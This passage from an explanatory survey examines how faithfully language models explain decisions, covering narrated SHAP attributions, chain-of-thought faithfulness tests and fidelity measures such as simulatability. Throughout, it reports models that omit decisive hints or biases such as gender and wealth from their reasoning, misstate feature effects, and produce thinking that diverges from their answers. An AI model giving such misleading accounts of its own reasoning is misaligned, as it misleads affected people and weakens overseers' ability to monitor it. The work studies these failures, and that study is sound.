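| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% | 81.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% | 60.5% |

The two small models did worst, getting the direction of a feature's effect wrong about one time in four. In 86% of the errors across all five language models, the text presented a feature that had helped the applicant as a reason for the refusal. Van den Bulck and colleagues call this a "plausible falsehood", a statement that sounds reasonable but contradicts the SHAP values. The small models made this error for between 51% and 59% of the favourable features, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

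Such errors are easy to make with the German credit data because three values that sound bad counted in the applicant's favour in the target model: having no checking account, having no known savings, and having a credit history labelled "critical". GPT-4o mini never described them correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so in 80% to 94% of cases.

For a third of the students, the table contained no reason for the unfavourable decision, because all three of the largest SHAP values pointed towards passing. Two of the language models described strengths as risks in these cases, telling students who had never failed a class that their record showed past difficulties. This situation may be less common outside the study. To get enough unfavourable decisions, the researchers assigned students to remedial classes at a predicted failure risk of only 10%, so many of these students were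 likely to pass.

GPT-4o mini also replaced some employees' actual feature values with the most common value among accepted employees, then wrote an explanation to match. In explanations for employees who had received outside job offers, it wrote that they had received few and that this might suggest a lack of confidence in their current role.

### Who gets the wrong explanation

Because particular feature values trigger the errors, groups of people who often have those values get worse explanations. In the employment data, one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour. GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, reasoning that longer experience goes with stability. About 53% of the women and 26% of the men had experience in that range. GPT-4o mini correctly stated the direction of the most important feature's effect for 37% of the women and 70% of the men.

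Van den Bulck and colleagues traced the cause by varying the protected attributes, such as sex, age and race, in the explainers' prompts. They had excluded these attributes when training the target models. In the prompts, they gave them correctly, left them out, or changed one while keeping everything else the same. The experience error also affected younger employees, and relabelling them as older hardly changed the accuracy of their explanations (34% before, 32% after), so GPT-4o mini was reacting to their work experience, not their age.

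Hiding the protected attributes therefore does not remove these errors. For women in the employment data, the values GPT-4o mini stated were 84% accurate when the prompt hid the attributes, compared with 96% when it disclosed them.

They found 19 statistically significant differences in accuracy between groups or between versions of the prompt, none of them in Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1. Using a more accurate explainer seems to solve most of this problem, but with so few errors and only 100 people per dataset, a small remaining difference would be hard to detect.

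Accurate narratives can still treat groups unequally. When the prompt disclosed race, Claude Sonnet 4.6 included a disclaimer that attributes such as race had played no part in the decision in 38% of narratives for non-white law applicants, but only 12% of those for white applicants. The disclaimer was true, but it took up part of the 250-word limit. Hiding race did help here. Narratives for non-white applicants mentioned about 15% of the features outside the top three when the prompt disclosed race, and 28% when it did not.

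GPT-4o mini made a worse error with students in poor health. It mentioned their health in 28% of narratives, and in nearly half of those mentions it claimed that health affected the outcome. The target model never used health, and the prompt included this fact. A check limited to the rows of the SHAP table would miss this claim, because health has no row.

### Rewriting after a failed check

Comparing a narrative with the table can also help correct it. He and Martens built a loop in which one language model, the narrator, writes and revises the narrative, and an evaluator extracts its claims and compares them with the SHAP table. In the basic design, the narrator is told only which feature has an error and whether the error concerns rank, sign or value, and must use the table to find the correction. In the second, another language model, the critic, gives the correction, for example by telling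 the narrator to change an influence from positive to negative. The third produces the same instructions with fixed rules. The fourth and fifth are the second and third with an added language model that suggests improvements in style.

The starting point was 100 narratives by an older version of DeepSeek, five datasets with 20 cases each. He and Martens generated the set four times and chose the worst run, to leave room for improvement. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role, the results were:

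| Design | Narratives with errors at the start | After one rewrite | After two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 30 | 6 | 3 |
| With critic | 30 | 13 | 9 |
| With rule-based critic | 30 | 10 | 8 |

Sign accuracy in the basic design rose from 95.8% to 100%, and rank accuracy from 90.5% to 99%. He and Martens had expected detailed instructions to work better than a bare error message, but they did not. Since each design was run only once, the gap between three faulty narratives and eight or nine may be partly chance. The two designs with a style adviser lost rank accuracy on four of the five datasets. Style advice can interfere with content. In one case, the adviser wanted to delete "slightly" from a sentence about the most important feature, which changes how important the feature appears.

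In tests by He and Martens, the three designs without a style adviser improved the texts of all five language models. Many of the remaining errors were false alarms, in which the evaluator misread a correct narrative. To reduce them, the researchers had five different language models extract the claims and took a majority vote, which helped with four of the five models that wrote the narratives.

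These gains are real but somewhat overstated, because the evaluator that triggers the rewrites also counts the errors at the end. Any mistake it misses stays in the text and is left out of the final score. He and Martens disregarded such errors, citing the earlier validation in which the extractor missed nothing. Their scoring also treats an unstated feature value as correct, so a narrator can eliminate an error by replacing a wrong number with "many" or "some" without giving the right one.

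### A perfect match with the table

The methods in this section all treat the SHAP table as ground truth. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues state that a narrative that matches the table is faithful to the target only if the table is too. SHAP values can be computed without error and still be unfaithful to the target, as the lending paragraph shows.

That paragraph gives every sign and value correctly, so a repair loop would not change it. But an applicant who reads it while considering whether to pledge a car as collateral would subtract 1.5 from 7, expect another refusal at 5.5, and decide against it. In fact, pledging the car would bring the score to 4, and the lender would grant the loan.

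The 1.5 is an average, but this applicant has high debt, so collateral adds the full 3 points to their score. The values also add up exactly to the score, which makes it look as if removing a feature would change the score by exactly that feature's value.

Better writing cannot fix this. Imagine a second lender that computes

score = 2L + 1.5H + 1.5N

and also refuses at 5 or more. For the same applicant and the same reference applicant, this formula gives a score of 7 and Shapley values of 4, 1.5 and 1.5. The two tables are identical in every cell. An explainer that works from the table must therefore give both applicants the same account, yet collateral would get the loan from the first lender and not from the second. Any statement the explainer makes about pledging the car is wrong for one of them. Agreement with the table is not agreement with the model, because the table does not record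 that debt and collateral act together.

The missing information is one number, the interaction between debt and missing collateral. For the first lender, the two add 3 points together and nothing separately, so their interaction is 3 − 0 − 0 = 3. For the second lender, it is 3 − 1.5 − 1.5 = 0. A fourth row with this number would distinguish the two lenders, and an explainer could then write that collateral matters to the first only because the debt is high. This is harder with real models. The 24 features in Geng and colleagues' credit data form 276 pairs, before counting groups of three or more, and a paragraph has room for perhaps four facts. For the applicant with the car, it would be simpler to query the lender's model once more with collateral included and put its output, 4, in the prompt.

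## Chain-of-thought as an explanation of the model that wrote it

If the lender has a language model judge the applications, the model's chain-of-thought looks like an explanation supplied with the answer, with no need to probe the model or describe its attributions in words. *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an explainer from the Canadian AI institute Amii, likens such text to what a tutor might say to a student.

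The reasons appear before the decision, which adds to the impression that they led to it. But the model does its computing in activations, the long lists of numbers that pass through its layers each time it picks a word, and only the chosen word appears in the text. The model then takes its own words as input, so they can affect the answer, but the design doesn't force the answer to depend on them. The model may need the text to work out the answer, as a person needs paper for a long sum, or the answer may depend on only one sentence. It is also possible that the activations favour "refused" so strongly from the start that any reasons the model writes will end in that decision.

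Researchers have found both faithful and unfaithful chains of thought. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews work in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it for the task, and other work in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes models that make a mistake in the text and correct it internally without changing the text.

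### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that reasoning text can omit the real cause of an answer. They planted cues in multiple-choice prompts, for example by reordering the answer options. The survey reports that models often changed their answers to follow the cue and then wrote logical-sounding reasons that didn't mention it.

These prompts were designed to mislead the model. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied ordinary questions instead. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model questions from eight multiple-choice tests and collected 100 samples of reasoning for each question, averaging about four sentences per sample. They then altered the reasoning and checked whether the model's answer changed.

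In the first test, the researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence, starting with no text, and made the model answer at once. If the model gives the same answer with none of the reasoning as with all of it, the reasoning probably didn't produce the answer. In the second test, another language model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there. One question says that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. When the 24% was changed to 20% in the reasoning, the model clearly used the altered text, calculating 6%, which was not among the options, and then choosing 4.67%.

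Lanham and colleagues scored both tests by plotting how often the answer stayed the same and measuring the area above the curve. A score of 0 means the answer never changed.

| Test | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Score, cutting | Score, mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
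| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The reasoning changed the final answer in more than 60% of the algebra samples, but in fewer than 10% of those from the school science tests. How much the model depended on its reasoning also had little to do with whether the reasoning improved its accuracy. On LogiQA, the model depended on its reasoning more than on any other test except algebra, but its accuracy rose by only about one percentage point.

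Two more tests ruled out less obvious ways the reasoning could mislead. The first checked whether the extra words helped only by giving the model more time to compute. The researchers replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, and accuracy did not improve. The second checked whether the wording carried hidden information. Another language model paraphrased the reasoning without seeing the question, and accuracy stayed almost the same on nearly all tasks.

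Larger models relied less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight tests, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, reliance also fell as models got bigger and sums got easier. A model that can do a task without writing out the steps depends little on the steps it does write, and a loan decision based on three facts is probably that kind of task.

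The tests measure whether the answer depends on the text, which is a weaker property than faithfulness. Lanham and colleagues point out that text can influence an answer and still misdescribe how the model reached it, and that reasons written after the fact can happen to be right. They had no independent way to observe the model's internal reasoning and compare the text with it.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 100 medical exam questions, they blacked out one piece of the question at a time, each corresponding to a step in the model's reasoning, and ran the model again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. By their measure, removals also corrected wrong answers more often than they spoiled right ones. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that the stated reasons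 were often unfaithful.

The result does not fully support that conclusion. Exam questions often include several signs that point to the same diagnosis, so removing one may not change the answer even if the model used it. The comparison of corrected answers with spoiled ones also relies on few questions, since ChatGPT-5 initially got only eight of the 100 wrong.

### Hints that go unmentioned

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues ran a version of the cue test on reasoning models, which are language models trained to write long reasoning before they answer. Researchers usually ask the model a question, then ask it again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". If the answer switches to A, the hint presumably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. Chen and colleagues found that the reasoning often did not mention the hint. Mehta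 (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, also found that models systematically underreport hints, in a study of more than 9,000 test cases.

Many newer models write a "thinking" section as well as the answer that the user sees. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models and collected 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint to a wrong answer. In 11.8% of these cases, neither the thinking nor the answer mentioned the hint. The thinking usually did mention it, but someone who read only the answers would have missed it in more than half of the cases. The two texts diverged in 94.7% of cases for Step-3.5-Flash and 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B.

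*Lie to Me* (2026) reports the same gap for GPT-OSS-120B, which mentioned hints in 93% of its thinking texts and in none of its answers. These rates come from a keyword search, so they are rough. The studies seem to disagree about which hints models mention least. *Lie to Me* found less acknowledgement of social pressure than of rule-breaking hints, while Young found that a professor's opinion was the hint models mentioned most openly. The difference may come from how mentions were counted, because Young's figure for the professor (58.8%) covers cases where both the thinking text and the answer mention the hint.

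For the lender's applicant, the gap matters more than the overall rate, because the refusal letter would normally contain the answer text, and the real cause is mostly mentioned elsewhere.

Afolabi and colleagues also tried hints on their three commercial models. When the hint pointed to a wrong option, Claude followed it 80% of the time, ChatGPT 74% and Gemini 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did. The researchers searched for set phrases, so they may have missed subtle mentions. A cue like Turpin's, where the correct answer in the prompt's worked examples was always in position B, no longer had much effect. The models chose a wrong option B on only 1% to 2% of the questions. Each prompt had only three such examples, so a longer run might have had more effect.

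A hint in the question is one influence among many, and a model might reasonably leave it out of its explanation as too obvious. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) avoids this problem by putting the influence in the reasoning itself. The researchers inserted a sentence into the thinking section that told the model to leave Einstein out of its answer. Some versions gave a mild reason, that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name, and others declared hatred of humans. The paper reports that the inserted reasoning changed the outputs and that the models did not disclose it.

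No leading AI developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure and report them differently, and Google DeepMind does not report them systematically in its safety framework reports. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, according to The Stack's article *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

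### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that reasoning text can mislead and is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. A later version (2026) adds that about 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought explicitly rely on the text to interpret the model, so their methods or safety arguments would fail if the text were unfaithful. The paper describes chain-of-thought as useful for communication and monitoring, and doesn't recommend giving it up. It recommends that researchers verify the text by other means, test its faithfulness rigorously, and report the results next to any claim about interpretability.

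Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that hint tests confuse unfaithful text, which misreports what produced the answer, with incomplete text, which may be accurate but leaves something out. Any short account of billions of calculations has to leave out nearly everything.

Zaman and Srivastava first reproduced the finding that models often don't mention the hints that change their answers. They gave three small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) a hint suggesting an answer, which was a professor's opinion, a tag in the prompt's metadata, or black squares next to the suggested option. When the models switched to the suggested answer, at least 80% of the reasoning texts did not mention the hint. They then ran other tests on these same texts. For one model, replacing the reasoning with three dots changed the answer in up to 60% of cases. Another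 test alters the model's parameters to make it unlearn one reasoning step at a time, then checks whether its answer changes. For the same model, at least half of the texts that could be tested contained a step whose unlearning changed the answer.

They also suspected that the models could mention the hint but often just didn't, so they sampled 128 responses per question. They computed

faithful@k = average of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

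where n is the number of samples that switched to the hinted answer, c is how many of those mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. The result is the chance that at least one of k samples mentions the hint. For Gemma 3 4B and the professor's opinion, it came close to 0.9 at k = 16. The other two small models stayed below 0.5, and for the metadata and the black squares more samples made little difference.

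Zaman and Srivastava take the steep rise as a sign of incompleteness. But if each sample had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 samples would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. An applicant gets only one explanation, which at that rate would omit the hint 87% of the time.

They argue that they aren't just picking out lucky samples, because luck would produce similar growth for every kind of hint. But luck can produce both steep and flat curves if the starting rates differ. With a probability of 0.1% per sample, 16 samples would give a chance of about 1.6%, which would look flat on the same chart.

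Their last experiment is more persuasive. It splits the effect of a hint into a part that acts directly on the answer and a part that goes through the reasoning text:

direct effect = average of [p(x with hint, c) − p(x, c)]

indirect effect = average of [p(x, c′) − p(x, c)]

Here p is the probability of the hinted answer, x is the question, c is the reasoning the model wrote without a hint, and c′ is reasoning that it wrote with a hint but that doesn't mention the hint. The researchers measure the indirect effect by removing the hint from the question and keeping c′. When the hint was the professor's opinion, c′ raised the probability of the hinted answer for all three small models on all three question sets. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect for the metadata tag, which gives the answer away, and generally smaller for the black squares.

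So the text affected the answer even when it didn't mention the hint. It is harder to tell how much of that effect came from reasoning. Lanham and colleagues noticed that a model almost always states its answer in the last steps. Unless researchers remove that statement, it could sway the final answer by itself. *Thought Branches* (2025) proposes a finer method, which restarts the model from different points in the text to see where the hint takes effect. The hint might cause one glaring error in logic, or a slight bias that builds up from sentence to sentence.

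The results mostly carried over to two larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and the reasoning model Qwen3 32B, except that under the metadata hint, Qwen's reasoning made the hinted answer less likely. The language model that judged whether a text mentioned the hint did so poorly, with 36% precision and 31% recall. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the dots and unlearning tests on texts that contained no hint words, and their findings held.

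Suppose a lender's language model would grant a loan, but a manager adds a note to the application saying "I'd turn this one down". The model writes about late payments and debt, then refuses the loan. If it would have granted the loan despite the note had it not written those reasons, then the reasons carried part of the note's effect, and on Zaman and Srivastava's account they were not a mere afterthought. But the applicant still doesn't know about the note and may pay down the debt only to be refused again, so it makes little difference to them whether the explanation was unfaithful or incomplete.

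Zaman and Srivastava are right that when reasoning text omits a hint, this does not prove that the text had no effect on the answer or that its stated reasons are false. The rates reported from hint tests are therefore poor estimates of how much reasoning text is unfaithful. But the main advice from Barez and colleagues still holds, because it requires only that the text can omit or misstate a decisive cause and that a reader can't tell when it has. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all reasoning text is faithful, and they too recommend combining it with other tests.

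### One reasoning text for both answer and explanation

If a model answers first and explains afterwards, it can make up reasons to suit the answer. Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025), in *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, propose producing both from the same reasoning. The model first writes a reasoning sequence. Two separate requests then start from it:

answer = LLM(input, reasoning, "ANSWER")

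explanation = LLM(input, reasoning, "EXPLAIN")

The explanation never sees the answer, nor the answer the explanation, so neither can bend to fit the other.

Cahlik and colleagues trained five language models to imitate simple classifiers, including a decision tree for fictional mortgage decisions. The reasoning for one applicant was "1,0,0,0,1", where the first four digits record the results of comparisons and the last is the decision. The model used this reasoning to produce both its answer, that the mortgage is issued, and an explanation that covered loan-to-value ratio, income, age and debt. The answer and explanation reached the same decision in all mortgage cases when they shared reasoning, compared with 82% to 88% when they did not.

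On a harder task, a random decision tree seven levels deep, shared reasoning raised agreement between the models' answers and explanations from about half to nearly 100%. Answers improved from around 50% correct to between 72% and 88%, while explanations fell from at least 97% correct to the same range. The models had been writing correct explanations for answers that were close to chance, but with shared reasoning they made the same mistakes in both. An explanation of a model should be wrong where the model is wrong, so the less accurate explanations are better for this purpose.

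The researchers also flipped digits at random in the reasoning from one model, Llama 3 8B, and almost all the changes turned up in the answers and explanations, so both were largely copied from the reasoning. Copying guarantees that the answer and explanation agree. But the answer may come from the last digit and the explanation from the first four, and the model may not have used those four to arrive at the last. It could have guessed the decision and still produced a matching answer and explanation.

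The models also learned from thousands of examples with correct reasoning and explanations, which the researchers could generate because they had built the classifiers. Nobody has such examples for a general-purpose assistant. Lanham and colleagues mention a stricter design in which the language model writes its reasoning as a program and an interpreter runs that program to get the answer.

### Comparing a stated rule with behaviour

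With data in tables, it is often possible to check a model's stated rule against its decisions without examining its inner workings. Suppose the lender's language model decides exactly as the old formula did, but describes its rule as "refuse anyone with late payments and high debt". For four of the 16 possible applicants, this rule gives a decision that differs from the model's. It refuses two applicants who have collateral and one or two late payments, and accepts two with three late payments and low debt.

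In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) made this kind of comparison with Claude Opus 4.6. They built 20 tasks in which different classes of points on a plane form patterns such as circles, spirals and checkerboards. The model saw 60 labelled points, labelled the points of a grid, and described the rule it had used. The researchers then drew the boundary that the described rule implied.

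In six of the 20 tasks, both the predictions and the rule matched the true pattern. In four, the predictions largely matched but the rule didn't. In the other ten, neither matched. The rule was therefore wrong in 14 tasks, but this doesn't show that it was unfaithful in all 14, because a faithful account of bad predictions would also differ from the true pattern. In the ten tasks where neither matched, the model may have followed its mistaken rule exactly. Only the four tasks with largely correct predictions and a wrong rule clearly show that the model did something other than what it described.

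The mismatch is easier to understand given a separate result: across the 20 tasks, the model's predictions agreed on 91% of the grid with those of a nearest-neighbour method, which gives each point the label of the closest known example. A model that behaves like this has no compact rule to report, so any rule it gives when asked for one is invented. Garnelo and Czarnecki don't claim to know the internal mechanism, and they recommend treating the explanations as a diagnostic aid, not as evidence of the computation.

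*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* compares self-explanations with SHAP values. Four open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters estimated the chance that a company would go bankrupt, a borrower would repay or a finance professional's licence would lapse. Each model explained itself by labelling each feature's impact from the feature's name alone. The researchers computed SHAP values for each model's predictions on 250 cases per dataset and correlated each feature's SHAP values with the feature's values. They counted correlations above 0.1 as positive, those below −0.1 as negative, and the rest as neutral.

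When the models gave only a label, average agreement ranged from 25% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 50% for Gemma 2 9B. Random guessing among the three labels would be right a third of the time. When the models also had to give a short reason, agreement rose for all four, to between 29% and 57%. Some of the disagreements were about the most important features. Qwen and Mistral, for instance, each said their most influential bankruptcy feature had a positive impact when its SHAP values were strongly negative.

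These models are small, and they predicted badly. On the licence data, two of them ranked cases worse than chance, and a judgement that is mostly noise is hard to explain accurately. A correlation also misses some real effects. For example, a feature that raises the risk at both very low and very high values may come out as "neutral". The labels are also the models' claims about their behaviour in general, so they don't show how the models explain a particular decision.

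The researchers suspect that words such as "cash" and "profit" in the feature names misled the models. They suggest replacing the names with neutral codes in the prompt, then restoring the names for human readers. Kroeger and colleagues used letters in a similar way, which removed one bias but introduced another.

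## How the fidelity of a verbal explanation is measured

Unlike a decision tree, a verbal explanation can't be run on new inputs. Someone has to turn "We declined this application because of a history of late payments and a high level of debt" into a prediction about another applicant before it can be right or wrong about them, and the result depends partly on how that person does it.

### One sentence and 16 applicants

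Suppose a reader takes the sentence to mean "refuse anyone with at least one late payment and high debt". The lender's model still computes 2L + 3HN and refuses at 5 or more. As noted earlier, the rule and the model disagree on four of the 16 possible applicants, so the rule's fidelity is 12 in 16, or 75%. The four are:

| Late payments | Debt | Collateral | Score | Model | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
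| 1 | high | yes | 2 | grants | refuses |
| 2 | high | yes | 4 | grants | refuses |
| 3 | low | yes | 6 | refuses | grants |
| 3 | low | no | 6 | refuses | grants |

This is less impressive than it sounds because the lender grants 10 of the 16 applications. Someone who read nothing and always guessed "granted" would be right 62.5% of the time.

The 75% also counts every kind of applicant once, as if all were equally common. With the same model and the same sentence, agreement changes with the mix of applicants. If 90% of applicants have no late payments and the rest are spread evenly over the other 12 combinations, agreement rises to about 97%, because the rule makes no errors on clean records. If instead everyone offers collateral, with late payments and debt spread evenly, agreement falls to 5 in 8, which is worse than always guessing "granted" (6 in 8).

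A different reader can change the score too, because the sentence leaves a lot open:

| How the reader takes the sentence | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|
| Any late payment and high debt | 12 of 16 |
| Two or more late payments and high debt | 12 of 16 |
| Any late payment, or high debt | 8 of 16 |
| Any late payment and high debt, unless there is collateral | 13 of 16 |

The first two readings get the same score but make different errors. The last reader scores highest by assuming that collateral protects an applicant, as it often does with lenders. That assumption came from the reader's knowledge of loans, but it raises the explanation's score.

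### Predictions with and without the explanation

Simulatability is how well a reader of an explanation predicts the target model's output on other inputs. In most recent work the reader is a language model, which can read thousands of explanations cheaply. When the other inputs are altered versions of the original one, researchers call the measure counterfactual simulatability. Yanda Chen and colleagues defined it for language models in 2023, and scored an explanation by how accurately the reader predicted outputs after reading it. As the lender example shows, a reader can be fairly accurate without any explanation.

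Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measure the difference the explanation makes. They give a language model a case, such as a patient's record, and it returns a diagnosis and an explanation. A second language model, the predictor, sees the case, the diagnosis and a slightly different case, and predicts what the first model will answer for the new one. It predicts once without the explanation and once with it. The first model then answers the new case, which shows whether the predictions were right. If A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it, then

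simulatability gain = A₁ − A₀

normalized simulatability gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

The second formula divides the gain by the largest possible gain. A value of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means they didn't help, and a negative value means they misled. For the lender, with "always granted" as the baseline, the first reading of the sentence scores (0.75 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or one third.

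The choice of new cases matters a great deal. Mayne and colleagues repeat an example from Chen's work in which a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. The model is then asked whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict its answer, a reader has to know what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill, which has nothing to do with the quality of the explanation. Random changes to the wording can also produce cases that would never occur.

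Mayne and colleagues avoided both problems by drawing the new cases from existing datasets and letting them differ from the original in at most two features. The seven datasets covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of cases and averaged the results over five predictors.

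The explanations raised accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalized gain of 11% to 36.5%. The average gain across models was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for the moral dilemmas. Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size.

No explanation could have reached a normalized gain of 100%, because a language model doesn't always give the same answer twice. The researchers estimated the ceiling for two of the models by running them repeatedly. A predictor that always chose the most likely answer would have reached 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The explanations reached about 35% for each, so inconsistent answers account for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

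In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, four men would die if the car continued and four women would die if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

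Most of the misleading explanations don't seem to come from a hidden bias, although that example suggests one. In the income task, changing a person's sex, race or age made a misleading explanation no more likely, while changing their education made it about one and a half times as likely. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly have difficulty describing how they use the facts most relevant to the task.

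### How much a model knows about itself

Any sensible text about a patient might help a predictor, regardless of which model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with an explanation from a model in another family that gave the same answer to the original case.

| Family | Normalized gain, own explanation | Normalized gain, another family's explanation |
|---|---|---|
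| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Self-explanations did slightly better in every family, and the researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. However, about nine tenths of the gain remained when the explanation came from a model that was explaining its own answer and had no information about the target. The predictors apparently learned mostly how a capable language model tends to judge such cases.

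Mayne and colleagues also conclude that self-explanations contain information that can't be derived from a model's inputs and outputs. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because the outside models couldn't query the target. An explainer that had seen a few hundred of the target's answers might have explained the target better than the target explained itself.

The normalized gain measures fidelity, because it depends only on the predictions, though they describe it as a measure of faithfulness. It is also an average, which, as they point out, offers little assurance where a single bad explanation could do serious harm.

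### Comparing the named causes with the real ones

A prediction score doesn't show which part of an explanation is wrong. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) compares the factors an explanation names with the factors that change the answer. In its opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It preferred the woman in 74% of 100 runs, and its explanations cited skills, character and age but never gender. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, GPT-3.5 preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70% of runs, and its explanations still didn't mention gender.

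To do this systematically, they have a second language model, GPT-4o, list the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages. GPT-4o then rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed and the rest left alone. The model under test answers each version 50 times. The causal effect of a concept C is

CE(C) = average of D(answers to the altered question ‖ answers to the original)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The explanation-implied effect, EE(C), is the share of the model's explanations that present C as an influence on the answer, which GPT-4o also judges. The score for a question is the correlation between CE and EE across its concepts. It is close to 1 if the explanations mostly name the concepts with large effects, and negative if they mostly name the others.

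A single question has only a few concepts, so its correlation would be unreliable. Matton and colleagues therefore fit a statistical model to the whole dataset, assuming that concepts of the same type, such as those about a person's identity, have effects of similar size.

The lender's sentence does badly on a simplified version of this test that uses the share of changed decisions in place of D. For the applicant with two late payments, high debt and no collateral, lowering the debt or adding collateral changes the decision, so each has an effect of 1. Changing the number of late payments to 0 changes the decision, but changing it to 1 or 3 doesn't, so late payments have an effect of 1/3. The sentence mentions late payments and debt but not collateral. The correlation between the effects (1/3, 1, 1) and the mentions (1, 1, 0) is −0.5, even though the same sentence matched the model's decisions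 for 75% of applicants.

Matton and colleagues ran the full test on 30 questions designed to bring out social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. The ranges in brackets are 90% credible intervals.

| Model | Bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

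The oldest model ranked first on both sets, but the intervals overlap so much that the order could easily be due to chance. The individual questions are more informative. In one, a rich man and a low-income man help at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, the rich man checks the oven, and the question is which of them is "generally incompetent". All three models almost always answered that this couldn't be determined. GPT-4o's explanations always mentioned what the men were doing, which had almost no effect on its answers (0.03), and never mentioned their wealth, which had a large effect (0.64).

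When Matton and colleagues removed the men's wealth from the question, both GPT models often picked the man who had asked for help. So the mention of wealth had been making the models decline to choose, probably because of safety training, but their explanations attributed this to the ambiguity of the question. The researchers report this as a new kind of unfaithfulness. GPT-3.5 also showed the kind they were looking for. It was more than twice as likely to pick the man asking for help if he was the rich one, and its explanations didn't reveal this either.

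One of the medical questions describes a 19-year-old cheerleader who collapses at practice, appears to have an eating disorder and refuses treatment. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's choice of long-term treatment (0.32), but Claude never mentioned it. Claude's explanations almost always cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had effects of 0.07 and 0.10. These explanations would have led a doctor who disagreed with the choice to question those two factors instead of her mental state.

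This test does not check whether an explanation gets the direction of a concept's effect right. An explanation that presented missing collateral as a point in the applicant's favour would still count as naming collateral. The sign checks used on narrated attributions would catch this error. The test also changes one concept at a time, and the researchers acknowledge that it can fail when concepts are correlated. For example, a rewritten CV might make a candidate 20 years younger but keep the same 25 years of experience. *LIBERTy*, a benchmark with datasets on disease, job applications and workplace violence, deals with this by starting from an explicit causal model of how each text is produced, so that a change to one concept carries through to everything that depends on it before a language model writes the altered text. Across five models, the methods tested on the benchmark left substantial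 room for improvement.

### Adding the opposite of the explanation

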